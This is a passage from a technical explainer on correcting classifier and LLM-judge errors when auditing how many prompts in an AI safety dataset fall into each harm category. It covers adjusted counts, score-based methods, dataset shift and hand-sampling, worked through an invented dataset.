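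The auditor could also ignore the classifier, read a random sample of the dataset and use the share of weapons prompts in it. Lee and colleagues worked out when correction beats this simpler method for the same number of hand labels. If the classifier has labelled a very large dataset and the hand-labelled sample is large enough, correction has the lower variance when:

s(1 − s) > [(1 − s) × Sp(1 − Sp) + s × Se(1 − Se)] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

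Applied to the invented dataset with 500 randomly chosen prompts, the two sides of this condition give the following standard errors, in prompts:

| Category | True count | Hand labels alone | Correction with the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6,000 | 219 | 157 |
| Hate | 3,000 | 205 | 148 |
| Self-harm | 900 | 128 | 143 |
| Weapons | 100 | 44 | 132 |

Correction is better for fraud and hate, slightly worse for self-harm and three times worse for weapons. The 500 prompts would include about five weapons prompts, which would give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. That is still too wide to refute a claim of at least 200, but it is narrower than the corrected interval and shows that the category is not empty.

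A classifier must be extremely accurate to help with a rare category. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, correction can have the lower variance only when both exceed about 85%, and then only for shares in a range around one half. That range is 17% to 83% when both rates are 90%, and 6% to 94% when both are 95%. For a share of 1%, both rates would have to be just over 99%.

Lee and colleagues compared seven language models with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough on that task for correction to be the better method, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the model.

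An auditor can use hand labels and classifier labels together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares the Rogan-Gladen estimator with PPI++, which does this. PPI++ starts from the category's share in the hand-labelled sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the share the classifier finds in the whole dataset and the share it finds in that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the classifier is less informative, so a poor classifier has little effect on the result.

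One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction over using hand labels alone is that a single calibration set can serve several datasets if the classifier's error rates are the same in all of them. An auditor with 20 datasets could then use every hand label to measure one set of error rates, instead of labeling a new sample from each dataset.

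## Do classifier scores improve on counting labels?

The corrections so far use only the classifier's labels. Many classifiers also give each item a score between 0 and 1 for every category, and the label is the category with the highest score. Counting labels therefore treats a prompt that scores 0.51 for weapons the same as one that scores 0.99, although the second is much more likely to be about weapons.

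To see what this costs, suppose the classifier gives each prompt in the invented dataset of 10,000 one of three weapons scores, and that the two higher scores lead to the weapons label:

| Weapons score | Weapons prompts | Other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.850 | 20 | 350 | 370 |
| 0.238 | 30 | 9,525 | 9,555 |

The top two rows hold the 445 prompts with the weapons label. Two-thirds of the prompts with the highest score are about weapons, but only 5% of those with the middle score are. An auditor who has the scores can count only the top row and correct that count in the usual way. With a calibration set of 50 weapons prompts and 500 others, the standard error falls from 132 prompts to about 50. That figure is rough because it depends on the one or two prompts among the 500 that would get the top score by mistake. Reading 500 random prompts would still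 give a slightly lower standard error of 44.

Quantification researchers have several rules for choosing the threshold. Median Sweep, for example, repeats the correction at many thresholds and takes the median of the results.

### Averaging the scores

Probabilistic classify and count estimates a category's share by averaging the classifier's scores for that category across all items. For weapons, the average is 26.6%, or about 2,660 prompts. That is six times the number of prompts labeled as weapons and 27 times the true count.

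The scores are calibrated, which means that among items with a score of 0.85, 85% belong to the category. But this holds only for the calibration data, where in this example half the prompts were about weapons and the rest had the same mix of fraud, hate and self-harm as the invented dataset. Half of all weapons prompts and 0.25% of other prompts get the top score, so 99.5% of the top-scoring prompts in the calibration data are about weapons. In the full dataset, where weapons prompts are rare, the same rates give 67%. Precision changes with the category's share of the data for the same reason.

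If c is the category's share in the data used for calibration, and A₁ and A₀ are the average scores of members and non-members, then on average:

average score = c + (A₁ − A₀) × (s − c)

For weapons, A₁ is 0.739 and A₀ is 0.261, so the average score moves only 48% of the way from 50% to the true share of 1%. The average score equals the true share when that share is c, or when the classifier separates the categories perfectly. An auditor who checks a claim of balance by averaging scores from a classifier calibrated on balanced data will therefore get an estimate biased towards confirming the claim.

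The adjusted form solves this equation for s, much as the adjusted count does for labels:

s = (average score − A₀) ÷ (A₁ − A₀)

For weapons, this is (26.60 − 26.12) ÷ (73.88 − 26.12) = 1.0%. With several categories, the auditor solves a set of equations as before, using average scores instead of label rates. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the auditor measures A₁ and A₀ directly and any consistent distortion affects all three averages. Scores are modestly more precise than labels here, with a standard error of about 114 prompts compared with 132, using the same 550 calibration prompts.

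### Updating the scores and the share in turn

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a different approach in 2002. It corrects each item's score for the new share, although the new share is what the auditor is trying to find. The procedure gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with the share in the data used for calibration, c, as the estimate s.
2. Reweight every item's score p to suit the current estimate.
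3. Average the reweighted scores to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always reweighting the original scores, until the estimate stops changing.

The reweighting is Bayes' rule with a new share:

reweighted score = (s/c) × p ÷ [(s/c) × p + ((1 − s)/(1 − c)) × (1 − p)]

In the first round, s equals c, so the scores stay the same and their average is 26.6%. In the second, s/c is 0.532 and (1 − s)/(1 − c) is 1.468. A score of 0.85 becomes 0.452 ÷ (0.452 + 0.220) = 0.67. The new average is 12.9%, which the third round uses in turn:

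| Prompts | Score in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | When stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.667 |
| 370 | 0.850 | 0.672 | 0.457 | 0.054 |
| 9,555 | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Estimated weapons prompts | 2,660 | 1,293 | 664 | 100 |

The estimate eventually settles at the true count, and the final scores match the true fraction of weapons prompts in each row. But after ten rounds the estimate is still too high, at 113, so an auditor who stops early will overstate a rare category.

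The procedure depends heavily on calibration. If the classifier gave the top 75 prompts a score of 0.990 instead of 0.995, the estimate would settle at about 51 weapons prompts instead of 100. This small change in score halves the odds that those prompts are about weapons, from about 200 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Few auditors could measure a score that precisely with a few hundred hand labels.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain why calibration matters so much. The procedure is a way of computing a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the shares under which the classifier's outputs on the new dataset would be most probable. It looks for the shares that maximise:

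Σ over items of log [Σᵢ (sᵢ/cᵢ) × pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the item's original score for category i. Any local maximum of this function is also a global maximum, so any standard optimiser can replace the rounds of updating. But the expression is the true likelihood only if the scores are true probabilities for the calibration data. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the right answer if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix based on them is invertible. With more than two categories, an item's scores must be calibrated jointly, not just separately for each category.

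Garg and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood estimation gives roughly the same result as the matrix correction if the auditor discards the scores and uses only the labels. Every item with the same label then gets the same probabilities, which are the shares of each true category among calibration items with that label. These probabilities are calibrated but crude. In experiments with simulated data, handwritten digits and small photographs, the version with finer scores had a mean squared error two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. Garg and colleagues attribute the gap to the information lost when scores are reduced to labels. They also cite earlier work in which maximum likelihood did worse than the matrix correction when the researchers skipped the calibration step.

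### Matching histograms

Distribution matching uses the scores without treating them as probabilities. The auditor draws one histogram of scores for the category's members in the calibration set and another for the non-members. The method then searches for the mixture of the two that looks most like the histogram for the new dataset. For weapons, three candidate shares predict the following:

| Weapons score | Observed prompts | Predicted at 0% | Predicted at 1% | Predicted at 5% |
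|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 274 |
| 0.850 | 370 | 354 | 370 | 436 |
| 0.238 | 9,555 | 9,621 | 9,555 | 9,290 |

A share of 1% fits exactly because the example uses the true histograms. In practice no share fits exactly, and the methods differ in how they measure the mismatch. HDy uses Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the fractions in each bin, so a gap of 50 prompts matters more in a small bin than in a large one. DyS generalizes this approach to other distances.

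Scores are harder to put into bins when there are many categories. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) introduces KDEy, which fits smooth distributions to the scores instead. On data with 28 product categories from a 2022 competition, KDEy's variants had lower errors than any team that entered.

### Precise Quantifier

These methods give a single estimate, and users often resample the data to get an interval. Precise Quantifier, which Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) introduce in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, is a Bayesian form of histogram matching for two categories. It treats the share and both histograms as unknown and estimates them together, by combining the likelihood below with prior distributions:

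log-likelihood = Σₖ [tₖ log(s × aₖ + (1 − s) × bₖ) + uₖ log aₖ + vₖ log bₖ]

The sum runs over the score bins, four by default. In bin k, tₖ is the number of items from the new dataset, and uₖ and vₖ are the numbers of calibration members and non-members. The unknown fractions of members and non-members that fall in that bin are aₖ and bₖ. A small calibration set leaves these fractions uncertain, which widens the interval for the share. The final interval is for the share in the dataset itself rather than in a population it was drawn from, which suits a coverage claim.

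For the 2025 tests, Igiraneza and colleagues simulated two categories with overlapping scores, and also used three collections of reviews. They varied the true share and the sizes of the calibration set and the new dataset. They measured how well the classifier separates the categories by AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The simulations gave these average interval widths:

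| AUC | Calibration items | Items in new dataset | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | 100 | 13 |
| 0.76 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | 500 | 7 |

These are 50% intervals, which should miss the true share half the time. If the errors are roughly normal, 95% intervals would be about 2.9 times as wide, so the 5-point interval would grow to 15 points and the 13-point interval to 38. Precise Quantifier's intervals were usually narrower than those of a Bayesian correction based on labels alone. The Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker procedure with resampling sometimes gave narrower ones, but they contained the true share less often than they should have.

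A 2026 revision of the paper uses 90% intervals and adds data from two competitions. On those data, Precise Quantifier again had the narrowest intervals, but the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker procedure gave more accurate estimates. On two of the review collections, Precise Quantifier's intervals missed the true share too often when it had 250 calibration items and 1,000 new ones. This matters for auditors because they will often have a small calibration set and a much larger dataset. Like the Bayesian correction that Flor and colleagues tested, Precise Quantifier also tends to overstate the share of rare categories unless the auditor changes its default assumption about that share.

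### What large comparisons found

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) tested 24 methods on 40 public datasets, on subjects such as credit applications, mushrooms and wine quality, in more than five million runs. In the tests with two categories, one category's share ranged from 5% to 90% in the training sets and from 0% to 90% in the test sets, in many combinations. The tests with three to five categories used 17 of the datasets and a smaller set of chosen distributions. One error measure was the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated shares. The other, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises methods that shrink a small category's estimated share almost to zero.

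With two categories, Median Sweep, DyS and another threshold method had the best average ranks, though none was best on every dataset. These methods did much worse with more than two categories, where the researchers had to apply them to one category at a time and rescale the results. Methods that handle all the categories together then ranked best, including the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker procedure and the constrained matrix correction with average scores. The matrix correction ranked lower on the measure that penalises losing small categories, particularly when there was little training data.

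*An overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used Amazon product reviews. One task had two categories, positive and negative, and another had 28 types of product. The organisers drew 5,000 test samples for each task, with 250 reviews per sample in the first and 1,000 in the second. They chose each sample's category shares at random from all possible distributions, then picked reviews to match. Their main measure was relative error, which divides the error in each category's share by the true share (with a small adjustment to avoid division by zero) and averages the results. They also reported the average absolute error.

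The next table compares five basic methods. The first column of results comes from Schumacher and colleagues and the others from LeQua 2024:

| Method | 3–5 categories, summed absolute error | 2 categories, relative error | 28 categories, relative error | 28 categories, absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 0.70 | 0.98 | 2.31 | 1.66 |
| Average scores | 0.56 | 1.27 | 2.68 | 1.93 |
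| Corrected labels | 0.39 | 0.16 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Corrected average scores | 0.29 | 0.13 | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

Classifier scores improved on label counts in every column, but only with a correction. Averaging the scores without one was less accurate than counting labels in all the LeQua columns. With two categories, correcting the label counts gave most of the improvement, and using scores added a little more. With 28 categories, correcting the label counts barely reduced the absolute error, while the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker procedure, which uses scores, reduced it by 19% compared with classify and count.

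Using scores doesn't always improve on counting labels. *Enhancing Quantification through Meta-Learning* (Gomes and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 methods on 100 two-category datasets. The score-based method DyS had the best average rank of any single method, but corrected averages of scores ranked below corrected counts of labels.

Seven teams entered LeQua 2024, and those with the lowest relative errors used more elaborate methods. With two categories, the winner combined several classifiers, each with its own DyS estimate, and had a relative error of 0.10. This was not a statistically significant difference from KDEy or the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker procedure. With 28 categories, the winner was a neural network that learned to predict shares from whole samples without classifying individual reviews. Its relative error was 0.92, so on average a category's estimate was off by nearly the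 size of the category. Its absolute error was 2.10 points, worse than counting labels. The team had trained it to minimise relative error, which gives small categories more weight. An auditor checking a minimum-count claim may want that weighting, but it would be a poor choice for estimating the shares of the largest categories.

In a third task, on star ratings, the shares changed little. The organisers grouped real reviews by product instead of imposing artificial shares. Averaging the scores without correction ranked third of 11 methods, and the two adjusted methods ranked last. Esuli and colleagues attribute the good result for averaging to the smaller change in shares.

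### From product reviews to harm categories

These comparisons are better evidence about the methods' general weaknesses than about which one an auditor should choose. The organisers drew the training and test reviews from the same pool, so negative reviews were alike in both. An auditor whose calibration prompts come from a different dataset can't assume that prompts in the same category are alike in both. The LeQua baselines were also trained on 5,000 or 20,000 labelled reviews, whereas a safety audit may have a few hundred hand labels and a language model that the auditor can't retrain.

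The shares also differ. When the organisers choose the share of positive reviews at random between 0% and 100%, only about one sample in a hundred has a share below 1%. Average errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a method estimates a category as rare as weapons. The 28-category samples include many small categories, but almost never one with 60% of the items, like fraud in the invented dataset. An auditor can run a more relevant test by setting aside part of the calibration set, drawing samples from it with the suspected shares, and comparing the methods on them.

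### When the model returns only a label

A language model may return only a category. If that label is treated as a score of 1 and every other category as 0, the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker procedure has no effect, because reweighting leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged and the estimate equals the uncorrected count. Overconfident scores very close to 0 or 1 cause nearly the same problem. The matrix correction is safer when only labels are available.

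The auditor can also get a rough score by asking one model several times or by asking several models. Five yes-or-no answers about weapons put each prompt into one of six groups, from zero yes votes to five, and the auditor can match these groups like any other histogram. The votes don't need to be independent, because Garg and colleagues show that if items have the same distribution within each category in both datasets, anything computed from an item alone does too. The auditor must use the same models, instructions and settings for the calibration set and the dataset.

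If the model outputs a confidence score, the auditor shouldn't assume it is a probability. One option is to recalibrate the scores on hand-labelled items, though a rare category may have too few members for this, and the recalibration may not hold for every subgroup of prompts. Another is to use only the order of the scores. Igiraneza and colleagues recommend bins that each contain the same number of calibration items, because they found these more robust to systematic bias than bins of equal width. Inflating all the scores without changing their order leaves each item in the same bin. But if the model gives almost every item a score of 95%, the bins can't separate them.

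The calibration set can show whether the scores are worth using. The auditor takes the prompts labelled weapons and compares the scores of those that are really about weapons with the scores of the false positives. The auditor then takes the prompts with other labels and compares the scores of the missed weapons prompts with those of the rest. If the scores look alike in both comparisons, they add no information to the labels, and the simpler correction will work just as well.

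## When do error rates carry over to another dataset?

An auditor who corrects the counts in one dataset using error rates measured on another assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both. For a rare category, even a small difference can change the conclusion. In the invented dataset of 10,000 prompts, 4.45% have the weapons label. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 3.79%, the corrected share is 1.0%, or 100 prompts. The corrected share would be 2.2%, or 216 prompts, if the false positive rate were 3.0%, and zero if it were 4.5%.

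An auditor who used 3.79% would report 100 weapons prompts in all three cases. Using more calibration prompts from the same source would not help, because the auditor would only get a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The confidence intervals described so far do not cover this error either, because they include only chance variation and are calculated as if the rates carry over.

### What has to stay the same

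The adjusted count requires the chance of each label, given the true category, to be the same in the calibration set and the dataset under audit. This holds under label shift, when the share of each category changes but the kinds of items within each category stay the same. Label shift is plausible if a builder has a model write prompts for each category, using the same instructions throughout, and then includes different numbers of them in the two datasets. It is not plausible if the calibration set contains blunt English requests and the dataset under audit contains jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards.

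Precision-based estimates, like the one for the balanced set of 1,600 prompts, instead require the chance of each true category, given the label, to be the same in both datasets. This holds if the builder chose items at random within each label, even if quotas changed how many items have each label. But precision depends on how common the category is, so a figure from a collection full of weapons prompts would be far too high for ordinary chatbot traffic.

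A difference estimator subtracts the average error in the calibration set from the labelled share. It is accurate only if this error stays the same in the other dataset, which is plausible for two batches from a pipeline whose sources and models have not changed. If the category's share changes, the average error changes too, even if the classifier behaves as before. For example, the labelled share of weapons is 3.45 percentage points too high when the true share is 1%, but 2.1 points too high when it is 5%.

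### Five estimators under label shift

Lee and colleagues compared these three methods with two simpler ones, counting the labels and using the calibration set's own share. They simulated a dataset in which half the answers were correct and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, as in their other simulations, Lee and colleagues' formulas give these average estimates at the two extremes:

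| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate with 25% correct in calibration set | Estimate with 75% correct in calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted labels | Not applicable | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration set's own share | True share | 25% | 75% |
| Difference estimator | Average error | 40% | 60% |
| Precision-based estimate | Truth given label | 32% | 66% |
| Adjusted count | Label given truth | 50% | 50% |

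Only the adjusted count gives the true share of 50% at both extremes. If the calibration set also had a share of 50%, every method except counting labels would be right on average.

The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, so the adjusted count was bound to do well. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets. They acknowledge that the error rates could still differ if the sets contain texts of different length, style or type.

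### When the mix of prompts changes

Under covariate shift, the mix of items differs between datasets, but items with the same features have the same chance of belonging to a category. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 invented prompts are role-play, such as requests to write a scene for a thriller, and the other 8,000 are direct requests. Weapons prompts make up 1% of each kind, and the classifier catches 70% of them in each. But it wrongly gives the weapons label to 10% of the other role-play prompts and about 2.2% of the other direct requests. These errors add up to the same 375 false positives as before.

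Suppose a second dataset has 5,000 prompts of each kind, still with 1% about weapons. The classifier would label 676 of these prompts as weapons, up from 445. The next table compares this case with a dataset in which the mix of prompts stays the same but the true weapons share rises to 5%. All corrections use error rates from the original 10,000 prompts.

| Method | Label shift: true share 5% | Covariate shift: true share 1% |
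|---|---|---|
| Counted labels | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| Adjusted count | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Precision-based estimate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Difference estimator | 3.6% | 3.3% |

The labelled shares are almost equal, although one dataset has five times as many weapons prompts as the other. A correction that uses only the labelled share therefore can't be right for both. Under covariate shift, the extra false positives raise the adjusted count to 448 weapons prompts, when the true count is 100.

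The precision-based estimate is closer but still too high, because the weapons label has different precision on the two kinds of prompt. Among prompts labelled weapons, 24% of the direct requests are about weapons but only 7% of the role-play prompts are. If the auditor corrects the labels on each kind of prompt with the rates for that kind, the estimate is exactly 1.0%.

In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general method. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated both overall and within many subgroups. For example, 20% of role-play prompts with a weapons score of 0.2 would be about weapons, and the same would be true of direct requests, Hindi prompts and short prompts with that score. They show that averaging such scores gives unbiased estimates of category shares under covariate shift, while corrections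 based on fixed error rates do not. In their simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, but that of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero.

They also tested the method on real data, estimating employment rates in different US states from census survey data and using a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both cases. However, the calibration data should cover the main features on which the datasets differ. If an auditor's calibration set had no role-play prompts, it would provide no evidence about the classifier's errors on them.

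An auditor may not know which subgroups matter. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a language model's scores using a numerical representation of the text, which can correct errors in groups that nobody has named. It works for a group if the representation captures the pattern of errors there, even if it doesn't identify the group's members. The paper also proves that scores for a group can remain badly biased if the representation captures neither the error pattern nor the group's membership. In an extreme case, half the prompts are harmful and every prompt scores 0.5, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall, even if all the harmful prompts are in Hindi and all the harmless ones are in English. Adding an input that marks which prompts are in Hindi removes this problem.

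Multicalibration does not correct for label shift within subgroups. If the weapons share rose to 5% among both role-play prompts and direct requests, applying the original precision for each kind of prompt would give an estimate of only about 1.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring a separate confusion matrix for each group, correcting each group's count and then combining the results. In this example, this method gives the right answer under both kinds of shift. But it requires enough hand labels in every group and assumes that the error rates within each group carry over.

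### Choosing between the assumptions

Wu and Resnick (2024) had already described the choice between these two assumptions in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. They suggest basing it on how the data came about. If people write reviews to express an opinion they already hold, the opinion shapes the text, so reviews with the same opinion should be alike across datasets. This favours the adjusted count and related methods. If readers decide whether a review is helpful, the text comes first and determines the category, which makes covariate shift more plausible.

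In safety data, prompts that a model wrote to fit a list of categories resemble the first case, and real user messages that annotators later sort by harm resemble the second. But Wu and Resnick point out that covariate shift alone does not guarantee stable precision. Two kinds of text can get the same score but have different chances of belonging to the category, so precision can change when their mix changes, as happened with the role-play prompts.

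The effect of a wrong choice was measured on simulated datasets of 20,000 items. Matching score histograms relies on the same assumption as the adjusted count, while averaging calibrated scores relies on stable precision.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Histogram matching | Average of calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores given truth | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
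| Scores given truth | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Truth given score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Truth given score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption could turn a share of 33% into 98% with a weak classifier, but the error was at most about seven percentage points with a strong one. A better classifier is therefore useful even when its error rates are known, because the choice of assumption matters less.

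The histogram method tends to exaggerate changes between datasets, while averaging calibrated scores tends to hide them. Their label-based versions, the adjusted count and the precision-based estimate, behave similarly on the weapons category. If the labelled share rises by one percentage point, the adjusted count rises by 1.5 points and the precision-based estimate by 0.15 points. In the calibration set, 0.3% of items without the weapons label and 15.7% of items with it are weapons prompts, so the precision-based estimate for any dataset must fall between those two values.

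Wu and Resnick also estimated the weekly share of toxic comments about news on three platforms in 2022, using a hand-labelled sample of comments posted in August 2021. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under one assumption and more toxic under the other. The two methods' estimates differed by much more than the sampling error. An auditor who can't justify one assumption over the other should calculate both estimates and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

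### Errors that depend on more than the category

Epidemiologists call misclassification "differential" when the error rates depend on something besides the true status. In the standard example, parents of sick children search their memories harder than other parents, so they report more exposures to a suspected cause even if the real exposures were the same. Errors that occur at equal rates in both groups shrink the difference between them, but differential errors can also exaggerate or reverse it.

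In safety data, a difference in language is one likely reason that error rates don't carry over. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested moderation tools in 11 languages on implicit hate and contrasting harmless text. A multilingual toxicity classifier missed between 19% and 54% of the hate, depending on the language, and flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless text. These cases were deliberately hard, so the rates may be lower on ordinary prompts. But if they vary this much between languages, an auditor who uses one pair of error rates for a multilingual dataset could find differences in hate content between languages that come entirely from the classifier.

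Error rates can depend on a text's script as well as its language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that gave text a higher unsafe score just for being in a non-Latin script. Its developers built extra multilingual data to break this association, which only partly worked, and flagging harmless text because of its script became the main type of error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of models that judge whether a response is harmful also varied considerably with the type of attack and the model that wrote the response. The evaluator for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference, so some of the error cancels, but its developers warn that error rates may vary across attacks, hazards and systems. If the false positive rate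 for one attack were five percentage points above average, a correction based on the average could overstate the share of unsafe responses for that attack by up to 11 points.

That amplification comes from the denominator of the adjusted count, Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. When J is small, a slight mismatch in error rates changes the adjusted count a lot. J can also differ greatly between tasks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 for judging which of two chat responses people prefer, but 0.05 for judging whether code is correct.

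Error rates can also depend on which model wrote the text, even when the task is the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions from two models. The judge's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but these were the estimates:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's (points) | 95% interval |
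|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted count, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjusted count, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse than no correction, and the interval was too narrow to include the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model fixed this overconfidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, which relies more on the hand labels when the judge is poor, identified the better model, but its interval also missed the true difference.

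These results are about grading answers, not sorting prompts into harm categories. But safety datasets often mix prompts from several models and human writers, as *SalamahBench* does, and an auditor should not assume that a classifier makes the same errors on prompts from every source.

### When the labelling model declines to answer

A language model may refuse to label an item, or answer "unknown". If it does so more often for some categories than others, the remaining labels give a distorted count even if they are all correct. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) calls this informative refusal. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race or ethnicity of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names and compared its answers with the voters' own answers.

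Haiku labelled only half of the voters in the four main groups, and 89% of those labels were correct. It left 75% of Black voters without a label, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Its labels implied that 9.7% of the sample was Black, although the true share was 25%. Most of this error came from the missing labels. Black voters made up 28% of the four main groups but only about 14% of those Haiku labelled, so the estimate would have been much too low even if every label had been correct.

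Safety training could cause similar gaps in labels for harmful prompts, although labelling them is a different task from inferring race from a name. Suppose the invented classifier declined to label half the weapons prompts and 2% of the others. The number labelled weapons would fall only from 445 to about 403, so the count would give little sign of a problem. An auditor who ignored the missing labels and applied the original error rates would estimate a weapons share of 0.5% instead of 1.0%.

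The auditor can correct for this by treating "no label" as another column in the confusion matrix. The classifier then gives the weapons label to 35% of all weapons prompts and 3.71% of the others, and 4.03% of all prompts have the label. The adjusted count is again 1.0%. But J falls from 0.66 to 0.31, so chance errors in the measured rates have roughly twice the effect. Reading the roughly 248 declined prompts would be a better use of time, since about 50 of them would be about weapons.

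Refusal rates may not carry over either. When Pipal and colleagues gave Haiku each voter's county as well as the name, the share it labelled fell to 31%. One wording of the request made it refuse 99% of names. An auditor should use the builder's exact instructions when measuring error rates, and ask whether the builder dropped the items the model refused, put them in "other" or sent them to a second model.

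Even the extended matrix corrects only the counts. Haiku answered "unknown" more often for older Black voters, so the labelled group was younger than Black voters as a whole. In a safety dataset, a model might refuse to label the most explicit weapons prompts but label the mild ones. The corrected count could then be right even though the prompts labelled as weapons were milder than weapons prompts as a whole.

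### Checks and their blind spots

One check is to split the calibration set by language, source, length and attack style, and compare error rates across the groups. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses 600 human-labelled responses to estimate its automated evaluator's false positive and false negative rates by harm domain and by the model that wrote the response. It includes confidence intervals and calls the breakdown preliminary. If the rates differ, the auditor can correct each group separately or limit the claim to groups with enough data.

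This check can't reveal a difference that depends on a feature nobody recorded, or errors on a kind of prompt that the calibration set lacks. It also misses small differences that matter for rare categories. An auditor would need about 2,500 non-weapons prompts in each group to distinguish reliably between false positive rates of 3.0% and 4.5%. With 250 per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, yet it would be enough to change the corrected weapons share from 2.2% to zero.

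Failing to find a clear difference in J is therefore weak evidence that error rates carry over. In the mathematics part of the study that compared Gemma and Qwen, the difference in J could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the adjusted count with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

Another check compares the distribution of classifier scores in the calibration set and the dataset. The overall distribution can change simply because the category shares changed, so the auditor should ask whether any mixture of the members' and non-members' scores from the calibration set could produce the new distribution. In the earlier example, half of the weapons prompts scored 0.995 and a fifth scored 0.850. If a new dataset of 10,000 prompts had 75 with the top score and 600 with the middle one, the count at the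 top score would imply a weapons share of 1%, and the count at the middle score would imply 15%. No single share fits both counts, so the distribution of scores within at least one category must have changed.

The comparison fails if the new false positives score like real weapons prompts, because they then look like an increase in the category. It is almost useless when the classifier returns only a label. Any labelled share between 3.79% and 70% is consistent with some true share of weapons prompts, so the role-play dataset would produce a plausible but wrong estimate of 4.5%. With four labels and four categories, the equations still have a solution, and only an impossible share, such as a negative one, would reveal a problem.

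Wu and Resnick suggest repeating the estimates with a second, independent classifier. If the two classifiers' estimates match under only one of the two assumptions, that assumption is more plausible. But two language models may make the same mistakes on role-play prompts, and their estimates would then match but be wrong.

The auditor also needs to know that the classifier has not changed. Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, began to give many comments much lower scores in May 2022. An auditor can detect such a change by rerunning the classifier on some of the calibration items and comparing the results with the originals. This check does not show whether the classifier's error rates apply to different prompts.

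The most direct check is to label a small random sample from the dataset itself. This can reveal a change in the error rates whatever the cause, including features that nobody thought to record. The main limitation is the sample's size. A sample of 300 prompts from the invented dataset would include about three weapons prompts, and about one time in 20 it would include none, so it would provide almost no information about sensitivity. It would also include about 11 prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled as weapons, compared with about 18 in a sample of the same size from the dataset where half the prompts are role-play. A count of 14 or 15 would be unsurprising for either dataset.

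A fresh sample also can't reveal mistakes that the human annotators share with the classifier, and its results may not apply to the next version of the dataset. But the auditor can estimate the category shares directly from the sample, without assuming that error rates carry over from another dataset.

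## Which items should an auditor check by hand?

The simplest unbiased estimate comes from a random sample of the dataset. The auditor draws n of the 10,000 invented prompts, giving each the same chance of selection, and reads all n. On average, the fraction of the sample about weapons equals the true share in the dataset, whatever the classifier's error rates are.

The drawback is the amount of reading. The standard error is √[s(1 − s)/n]. For a weapons share of 1% and a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, or 20 prompts, n must be:

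0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² = 2,475

The 95% interval would then run from about 60 to 140 weapons prompts, narrow enough to refute a claim of at least 200. But the auditor would have to read 2,475 prompts to find about 25 that concern weapons.

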